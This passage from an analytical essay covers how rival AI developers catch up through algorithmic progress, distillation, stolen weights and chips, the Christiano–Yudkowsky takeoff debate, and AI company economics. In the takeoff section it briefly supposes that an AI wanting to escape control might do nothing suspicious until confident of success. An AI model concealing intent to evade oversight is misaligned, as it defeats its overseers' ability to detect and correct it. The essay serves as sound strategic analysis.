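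At the threefold rate, a Chinese developer seven months behind would need more than half the leader's compute, unless its own compute was growing or it had help from elsewhere. At least some followers use far less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4, a much weaker model released two and a half years earlier, took more than 10²⁵. The threefold rate with a fixed budget therefore doesn't explain the lags that testers have measured. The sixfold rate comes close to explaining them if followers' budgets grow as fast as the leader's, and the higher rates can explain them without that assumption.

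### Why the estimates differ

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that a developer gets from better methods with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on the outputs of existing models and copy methods that have already worked.

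A catch-up rate of sixteenfold a year therefore already includes the gains from distillation and copied ideas, so adding a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

The threefold estimate leaves out most of that help. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and work through problems. The sixfold estimate uses newer models and broader tests, but excludes distilled models because part of the compute behind them went into training the stronger model they learned from.

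The sixfold figure is also highly uncertain. The separate estimates for the three Llama families are fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the twentyfold result but found no strong reason to drop it, and their overall range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

MIRI's estimate relies on a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the post's author picked out the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models. The lines imply that the compute needed to reach a given score fell between about twofold and nearly 30,000-fold a year, with a median of sixteenfold. The sixtyfold figure in the title is an average that gives more weight to the lines the author considered more trustworthy. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at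 twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

One critic commenting on the post suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had produced the high result, because both used unusually large amounts of compute for their level. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at sixteenfold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Later models may also owe some of their scores to training on similar test questions, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The same critic still predicted that the training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score would fall roughly thirteenfold within a year. The median is a better guide than the weighted average, but it probably still overstates real progress somewhat.

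Better data may explain more of the fall than better algorithms do. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-wrote both papers behind the lower rates, points out that DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2. Tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, and their designs don't seem different enough for that. But developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found that the remaining gains came to only about 1.6-fold a year.

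The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, the scale of large models in 2023, gives a factor of more than 20,000. If that is right, small developers have gained much less from a decade of research than the averages suggest, and anyone trying to catch up with a few chips will wait longer than the table indicates. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest factor is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

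Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the best-guess rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a year to match the leader's current capability. Across the interval, it would need from seven months to more than three years.

### Ideas, staff and proof that something works

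Much of what a follower needs is public, including the transformer and the methods for getting models to reason step by step and training them on human feedback. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that such ideas spread too quickly for any country to monopolise them. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers combined techniques from Western research while short of compute. Other Chinese developers then built on R1 and released competitive models within months.

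However, leading developers now publish less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Published research therefore explains how followers can build good models, but it less easily explains how they match the newest ones within months. To reproduce recent advances, followers have to work out the method from the product, discover it independently or learn it from someone who knows it.

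Pilz and his co-authors think that unpublished improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies, though they offer no measurements. People who have worked on a large training run know which approaches failed, and papers rarely report this. Improvements probably spread this way most among the leading American companies, which recruit from the same pool of people.

Movement of staff seems a weaker explanation for China's progress. Dotterrer cites an analysis of about 200 researchers listed on the DeepSeek-R1 paper. Nearly all were educated at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Some may still have worked for American companies or known people who did. But China also now has many more leading researchers of its own. Its institutions employed 11% of the world's top AI researchers in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59%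 to 42%.

A follower also benefits from knowing that a result is possible. A company that tries a new training method has to fund the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and it may give up too early. Once a rival has shown that the method works, a follower can commit money and people with more confidence, even if it knows few of the details. MIRI's post mentions this as one reason catch-up would be faster than progress at the frontier.

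The effect of knowing that a result is possible is hard to measure separately, because the release that proves it also gives followers something to study. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that training a model to reason at length improved its performance. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on several tests about four months later. Its developers could have benefited from that proof, from published research and from o1's visible behaviour, and the timing can't show how much each helped.

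### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model learns from these worked examples, so it doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

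DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Its developers had BERT's parameters and the full set of probabilities BERT gave for each word, whereas a customer of a commercial model usually sees only the finished text. The result is therefore better evidence of what a developer can do with its own model, or a stolen one, than of what a rival can do as a customer.

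In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) it said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

Anthropic's accusations went further in September. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot alone. It said that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own and used the exchanges, including transcripts of Claude's reasoning, for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of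 similar rerouting and alleged that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). EconoTimes noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

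China rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article adds that American developers have learned from others' work too. It cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

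Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its counts of accounts and exchanges deserve some weight, although it competes with the companies it accuses. The effect of the exchanges on those companies' models is much less clear. If each of Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, less than 1% of a five-trillion-token training run. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it could make a real difference in post-training, where developers use smaller collections of carefully chosen examples. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July, so some of the exchanges came too late to help that model.

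Distillation works best for the skills that the follower's questions cover, so a developer that collects mostly programming answers should expect its model to improve mostly at programming. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it nearly matched the leading models at front-end coding but was far behind them in cyber capability. But it would probably look much the same if Moonshot had concentrated its own training on coding, so the pattern is weak evidence of distillation.

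Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible because a follower has little reason to collect refusals and can leave them out of its training data. But Anthropic gave this claim as a reason for governments to act, and DistilBERT's results don't test it.

A follower also can't distill a model before it has access to the model's answers, so an internal model is out of reach unless someone leaks its outputs. After release, the leader can close suspicious accounts, but that may slow a follower down without stopping it. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

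### Stolen and leaked weights

A follower that steals the leader's weights has the same model on the day of the theft, even if the leader has never released it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Pilz and colleagues consider rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups to be possible thieves.

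The thief can also retrain the model for its own purposes, remove safeguards, or distil from it using the full word probabilities, which ordinary customers don't see. It doesn't automatically get the training data, the methods or the staff who know how to build the next version. It could therefore fall behind again when the leader builds its next model, unless it learns enough from the stolen one to keep up.

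Outsiders can put leaked weights to use quickly. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and within weeks, according to the Modern War Institute essay, programmers had produced versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on less hardware. LLaMA was well behind the frontier at the time, so the leak didn't give anyone parity with the leader. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July. Outsiders can do the same things with published weights as with stolen ones, but the developer chooses when to publish.

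### The follower's own chips

Every route except stolen or published weights still requires a substantial training run, so a follower's chips affect how soon it can use what it has learned. Having more chips reduces *R* in the formula for catching up. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute suddenly obtained five times as many chips, better methods would have to make up only a twofold difference. At the sixfold rate, the developer's wait would fall from 15 months to less than five.

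The example cluster in the first section performs 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer got 40% of that in practice, it would need about 160,000 H200s to repeat the leader's run in 90 days. A follower with a tenth of the compute would need 16,000.

National figures give only a rough idea of what followers have. Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, but most do other work and they vary enormously in size. His comparison of spending is more informative. The largest American cloud companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Power may constrain China less than the United States, since China has more than double the generating capacity and is adding capacity 15 times as fast.

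The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers but kept the newer Blackwell chips restricted. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H200's generation, so the permitted chips were good enough for very large training runs.

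Analysts disagree about how much the controls slow China down. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence credited part of China's recent progress to researchers who adapt their models to domestic chips, and thought this raised doubts about the value of the controls. Tom's Hardware reported late in 2026 that the lag might grow as chips became harder to get. The two views are compatible if the controls make Chinese developers both slower and more efficient than they would otherwise be.

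Some restricted chips reach China anyway. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath before leaders of two House committees. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said that any of them were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

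Two days later Huang was more direct, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said the smuggling was happening among his customers' customers and buyers further down the supply chain. He also maintained that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre operator that lawmakers were asking about, had not diverted hardware. Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

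Huang had a commercial reason to deny that smuggling happens, which makes his admission more credible. The effect of smuggling on the lag depends on the number of chips smuggled. H200s commonly come in servers of eight, so the follower in the example would need about 2,000 smuggled servers to build its whole cluster, and 20,000 to match the leader's.

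## Will weaker systems always come first and take away the leader's surprise?

So far, weaker systems have come first. Since GPT-4, no record holder on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more than about five months of progress ahead of the one before it. Researchers disagree about whether this will hold for the first AI system that can transform the economy. If it does, rivals will already have something nearly as good, and the builder will gain little from being first. Otherwise, a developer could turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one in a single step.

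### Christiano's case for gradual change

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued that before anyone can build a very powerful system, someone can build a slightly worse one, because that takes less compute and fewer good ideas. The slightly worse system would still be worth a great deal of money, so someone will build and use it, and the economy will start to change. When the more powerful system arrives, its builder will have to compete with people who have almost the same thing.

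Christiano asks us to suppose that a company can raise $X to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much, train a system that could merely transform the world, and collect the profits for six months. By the same reasoning, a rival could have spent less on an earlier system that gave it a large military advantage, then used that advantage against the later builder.

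Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow" takeoff, though doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which is extremely fast by ordinary standards. In a later debate he spoke of AI progress with doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If the doubling time kept halving, all the doublings would fit into 24 months.

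Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model with a similar pattern, in which early coding systems speed up AI research a little and near-human systems eventually do most of it. Christiano himself saw about a one-in-three chance that takeoff would be fast rather than gradual, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's objections

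Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that weaker precursor systems will come before the powerful one, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but a tiny fraction of the effect on the world. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

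One reason for such differences is that some processes have thresholds. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads to *m* further neutrons on average. If *m* is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and 22,000 neutrons dwindle to about one after 10,000 generations. If *m* is 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 over the same number of generations. A process in which AI systems improve their successors might have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size.

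Christiano replied that if some system could improve itself to an extreme level in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have done it first. The reactor example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. At *m* = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. This is quick in a reactor because each generation lasts well under a second. If a generation of AI research took a week, one doubling would take 13 years. Crossing a threshold would therefore cause a sudden change only if AI research quickly moved well past it, or if each generation became very short.

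Yudkowsky also argued that a system might have 19 of the 20 necessary insights and still be of little use. He imagined an AI with perception, a library of concepts and several kinds of memory, all of which chimpanzees have. Someone then adds the ability to reflect on its own thinking, and the AI can suddenly do far more. Christiano agreed that individual projects often start working when someone supplies a missing piece, but he doubted that this would happen at the frontier, where well-funded teams have already found the easy gains.

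A capable precursor might not change much if nobody can use it. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly speeds up vaccination, because testing and approval take most of the time. Yudkowsky thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and destroy the world with the same technology before regulators approved the car. He also expected some developers to hide a powerful prototype because demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention. An AI that wanted to escape control might do nothing suspicious until it was very confident of success.

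The argument from regulation is weaker for software that customers can use without anyone's approval, and AI companies have found many buyers for systems far less capable than those Yudkowsky describes. The argument about hidden prototypes is stronger, because developers already use some models internally for weeks or months before release, so outsiders may not have the best existing precursor.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that developers are trying to make AI useful, while evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. He therefore expects developers to find valuable abilities earlier and improve them in smaller steps. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but it doesn't rule one out, because developers can only pursue abilities they know how to produce.

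### Hanson's many sources of progress

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had an earlier version of this dispute in late 2008, in a series of blog posts that they later collected in a book. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom".

Hanson thought a capable AI would need a large stock of knowledge, tools and partial methods, and that no single project would produce them all. He therefore expected progress to come from many sources. Even a project with a new idea would depend on other people's ideas for the rest. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights that one project might find and exploit alone.

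By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. He pointed to GPT-3 and two systems from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of proteins much better than specialists expected. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the only organisation that knew how to combine so many existing ideas into one working system.

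In the follow-up conversation "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", Christiano repeated his view that Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo was. He thought AlphaGo looked abrupt because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. Progress may have been much smoother relative to the money and work invested. He expected such jumps to be harder in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, but he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

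AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a rich newcomer can transform a neglected field, but weak evidence about a field where several rich companies already compete. The spread of methods between AI developers also supports Hanson, since followers have matched leading models within months partly by using other people's research, data and model outputs.

### When spare chips produce a large step

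A new insight has a much larger effect if chips are available that older methods could not use. If a developer is already training on every chip it can get, an insight that makes training twice as efficient adds only 0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 points of capability, using the previous section's formula, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, with *k* at 0.168. The frontier on that scale rose by about 0.55 points a year, so the insight is worth two and a half months of progress.

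Now suppose that the old method did not benefit from larger training runs, so the developer was using only a hundredth of its chips. If the insight also removes this limit, the developer can use 100 times as many chips, each twice as effectively. It gains 0.168 × ln 200 ≈ 0.89 points, or about 19 months of progress. Yudkowsky described a more extreme case, in which someone assembles the pieces of general intelligence and then builds a brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips.

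Defenders of gradual change can answer that somebody with slightly worse algorithms would have used the same spare chips slightly earlier. This argument holds if algorithms improve in small steps. But if using the chips at all requires a single insight, the first system with that insight gets the whole benefit.

Current methods benefit from more compute, so developers keep paying for larger training runs. This leaves less room for a training overhang. Developers have a large inference overhang, but they could also run many copies of the previous model. Running many copies of a new model therefore gives the leader the advantage of surprise only if each copy is suddenly much more useful.

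That could happen if people are needed to supervise the copies. Suppose a developer can run 320,000 copies, the lower of the earlier estimates for a large training cluster, and has 1,000 supervisors on duty at any time. If each copy needs a supervisor for 5% of its working time, the developer can use 20,000 copies. At 1% it can use 100,000, and at 0.3% all of them.

Christiano expected the human share to shrink gradually, with people adding only modestly to output by the time they left the process. In that case, the number of useful copies would grow over several model generations. But if one new model cut the need for supervision from 5% to 0.3%, it would grow sixteenfold at once. Rivals with the previous model would have the same number of chips but could use only a small part of them for this work.

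### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology to estimate roughly how common it is. For each measure of performance, its researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new advance represented. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a single invention raised it by 120 units, that would be a 120-year discontinuity.

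Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced more progress at once than the earlier trend would have produced in a century, and five more produced between 10 and 100 years' worth.

The study can't show how often technologies in general make such jumps, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends its researchers thought might contain large discontinuities. AI Impacts therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. A jump on one measure also may not affect the world much. For example, a material may set a record in the laboratory long before anyone can manufacture it.

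Still, ten cases are enough to show that a technology can make a century's worth of progress without a long series of intermediate steps. Christiano accepts that his pattern has exceptions, and considers nuclear weapons the biggest one. The study gives some reason to take the possibility of such a jump in AI seriously, but no reason to treat it as the most likely outcome.

### The largest steps between leading AI models

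Steps at the AI frontier have been far smaller than the discontinuities AI Impacts counted. Since GPT-4, the largest gains by a new record holder over the previous one have been about six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both came from OpenAI, with o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, six points is about five months of progress. The smallest discontinuities AI Impacts counted equaled ten years of progress, 24 times as much.

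Measuring a step in years, though, can make it seem less important than it is. Five months of progress in AI can matter more than ten years in a technology that hardly changes. The comparison shows that leading models have kept close to their own trend, but a step that stays on trend may still have large effects.

The two o1 models are also the best recent example of how much progress a single insight can bring, in this case training a model to reason at length. Together they raised the record by about 12 points in three months, a gain that would have taken ten months at the later average pace. Even so, OpenAI sold a weaker version first, and the insight gave the company only a short lead over DeepSeek.

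Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test launched in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the beginning of September, less than six months after the launch.

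GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's method for managing the model's working context. The 62.7% score, from the standard software, is the fairer comparison with other models. But the difference supports Yudkowsky's point about missing pieces, since changing the software around a finished model raised its score by 37 percentage points without further training.

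### How steady progress can produce sudden scores

Both records can be accurate because benchmark scores are a poor measure of differences in capability. In Epoch's formula for expected scores, the score stays near zero while a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, rises quickly when the two are close, and then levels off.

If capability rises by seven points in six months, the average recent pace, the score on a benchmark with a slope *a* of 0.83 can rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. That slope is about four times as steep as the one in the earlier example, but the formula gives this result without any jump in capability.

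The intermediate score fits this explanation fairly well. The formula implies that if capability rises in a straight line, so should the logarithm of the odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). For ARC-AGI-3 it rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, about one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from different developers' models are too few to establish a trend, and developers may also have worked harder on this kind of task once the benchmark was public. Either way, a sudden breakthrough isn't needed to explain the scores.

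The overall index can also hide real jumps because it combines many benchmarks. A model that suddenly masters one skill and improves little elsewhere gains only a few points. If that skill were doing AI research without supervision, the model might have a very large effect despite its small gain on the index.

A bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to test their views on results like these. In early 2022 they estimated the probability that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

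By their agreement, Yudkowsky would receive one "bit" of credit for winning, which means that someone who had thought the two views equally reliable should now consider his twice as likely to be right as Christiano's. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were weak evidence about the pace of progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. Christiano had underestimated how soon AI would reach this standard, but the result is poor evidence that it got there in a jump.

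We can't tell from either kind of record what will happen with systems beyond today's. Before a reactor reaches its threshold, *m* can rise smoothly, and nobody can tell from the measurements that anything will change unless they know where the threshold is. Similarly, the index could keep rising by 14 points a year while AI systems became able to improve their successors without help. A sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that such a threshold exists either, because a model can become much better at unfamiliar games without becoming much better at AI research.

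The public record also contains only the models that developers chose to release or announce. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on fairly arbitrary decisions about when to release something. A developer that improved at the average pace but released nothing for a year would surprise its customers with a 14-point step, more than twice as large as the one from o1. He also thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

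## Does selling an earlier, weaker system pay?

Selling a model can pay even if a better one replaces it within a year, as long as rivals need a few months to match it and prices don't collapse once they have. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. The difference almost covered the company's other spending, including its work on the next models. In 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to covering its costs.

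Christiano's case for gradual change depends partly on weaker systems being profitable. If they lost money, a developer might do better to save its chips for a more powerful system and surprise everyone.

### Margin, payback and company profit

People who disagree about whether AI companies make money are often using different measures. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly inference. If a customer pays $10 for answers that cost $4 to produce, the gross margin is 60%. Payback compares the gross profit a model earns over its life with the cost of developing it. A company's annual profit or loss is that year's sales minus that year's spending, much of which goes on models that are not yet for sale.

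A company can therefore earn a good margin on every answer, recover the cost of every model and still report a loss every year. Dario Amodei described this pattern in an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his simplified example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. That year it also spends $1 billion on a new model, which earns $2 billion in 2025 while the company spends $10 billion on the next one. Each model would be profitable as a separate business, but the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

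Let *C* be the cost of the model now on sale, *m* the multiple of that cost it earns after serving costs, and *k* the factor by which the next model costs more. The company's result for the year is

(*m* − *k*) × *C*.

In Amodei's example *m* is 2 and *k* is 10, so the company loses eight times what its current model cost to develop. It would break even if the next model cost twice as much as the current one, or if customers paid ten times what the current one cost.

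The arithmetic is correct, but a developer may not be free to lower *k*. If it stops increasing its spending while its rivals keep increasing theirs, they will overtake its model sooner and *m* will fall too. The cost of a single model also depends partly on what is counted. Failed experiments, salaries and data all contribute to several models, and a developer that counts only the final training run will find that almost every model pays.

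### How long must a $5 billion model stay ahead?

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and its developer sells it for 12 months. It earns $1 billion a month in gross profit until a rival matches it, and a quarter of that afterwards. If the rival needs *L* months, the total in billions of dollars is

*L* + 0.25 × (12 − *L*) = 3 + 0.75*L*.

The model breaks even when this equals 5, which gives *L* ≈ 2.7 months. Every further month without a match adds $750 million.

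The table shows the profit or loss after development costs for other leads and for different falls in monthly profit.

| Months until a rival matches the model | Profit falls to 10% | Profit falls to 25% | Profit falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$3.8bn | −$2.0bn | +$1.0bn |
| 2 | −$2.0bn | −$0.5bn | +$2.0bn |
| 4 | −$0.2bn | +$1.0bn | +$3.0bn |
| 6 | +$1.6bn | +$2.5bn | +$4.0bn |

If a developer keeps half its profit after a rival catches up, it doesn't need a lead for selling the earlier, weaker system to pay, but if it keeps a tenth, it needs a lead of more than four months.

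A developer's profit can fall by three quarters even if its prices fall by less. Suppose customers pay $1.25 billion a month and serving them costs $0.25 billion, leaving a gross profit of $1 billion. If the developer cuts its price by 60% and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $0.5 billion and gross profit to $0.25 billion. If the lower price doubles usage, revenue is $1 billion and serving costs are $0.5 billion, so the developer keeps half its original profit but needs twice as many chips to meet demand.

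Cutting the price before any rival arrives makes a long lead more important. With a 20% cut from the first day and the same usage, the model earns $0.75 billion a month while it is ahead. If competition still pushes profit down to $0.25 billion a month once the lead ends, the break-even point moves from 2.7 months to four.

The developer's own next release also matters. If it replaces the model after six months, the old model must stay unmatched for 4.7 of those months to earn back the $5 billion spent on it. A model replaced after four months can't earn that back even with no competition. Replacing it may still be right, because the $5 billion is already spent and the decision should depend only on which model will earn more from then on.

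The record of past leads gives different answers depending on which rival drives down prices. The median record holder on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept its place for about seven weeks. If profit fell when another model took the record, the example would lose about $0.8 billion. If it fell only when an open-weight model caught up, after about four months, the same model would make $1 billion. (Both results assume that sales start at once, since any months the developer spends using the model only internally come out of the most profitable part of its life.)

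### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October and amended a week later to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited. The 2025 figures are more reliable because American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus.

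In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, a gross margin of 85%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier the margin was 12%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee, which Anthropic counts as a sales cost. After those fees and marketing, it kept 66% of its revenue.

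Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, had expected a much lower gross margin, about 44% for the second quarter. But Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue that quarter for every dollar it spent on compute, including training. Even if all of that compute had gone to customers and none to training, Anthropic would have kept 52% of its revenue after paying for it.

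Part of the margin came from a shortage of chips. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than its compute could supply, and it had bought much of that compute 12 to 18 months earlier. When demand surged, revenue rose much faster than the cost of the chips already in place. In early 2025 the company had earned only 40 cents per dollar of compute. The ratio could fall again if new chips arrive before there are enough customers to pay for them, a risk Anthropic acknowledges.

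Research and development took most of the gross profit. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculated that the half-year gross margin would drop to about 55.5% if half of research and development spending counted as a cost of sales. This implies total research and development spending of about $9.7 billion. Subtracting all of it from gross profit would leave about 26% of revenue. Sales, partner fees and marketing cost another $3.2 billion and other expenses were about $1.7 billion, so the company had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

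The next table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for 2025. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement public and the Financial Times verified it.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result | Costs per dollar of revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
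| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | −$20.9bn | $2.60 | Audited, known from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6bn | $12.7bn | −$8.1bn | $2.75 | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | +$1.0bn | $0.92 | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | −$0.6bn | $1.03 | Unaudited |

Anthropic's 2025 costs come from a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, published in The Korea Times as *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent slightly more than OpenAI for each dollar it earned, but a few months later it was making an operating profit. OpenAI's 2025 loss is therefore a poor guide to how either company did in 2026.

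The much larger net losses in the headlines come mostly from an accounting adjustment, not from selling models. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of it to the adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable too, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss.

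A company can also have an operating loss and still bring in more cash than it spends. Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026, but OnlyCFO found that its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, or $3.4 billion after it paid for equipment. One reason is that some of its expenses didn't use cash, such as $2.2 billion in employee pay that it gave as shares. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion therefore can't be used to tell how much cash it used in 2025.

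### Have individual models earned back their cost?

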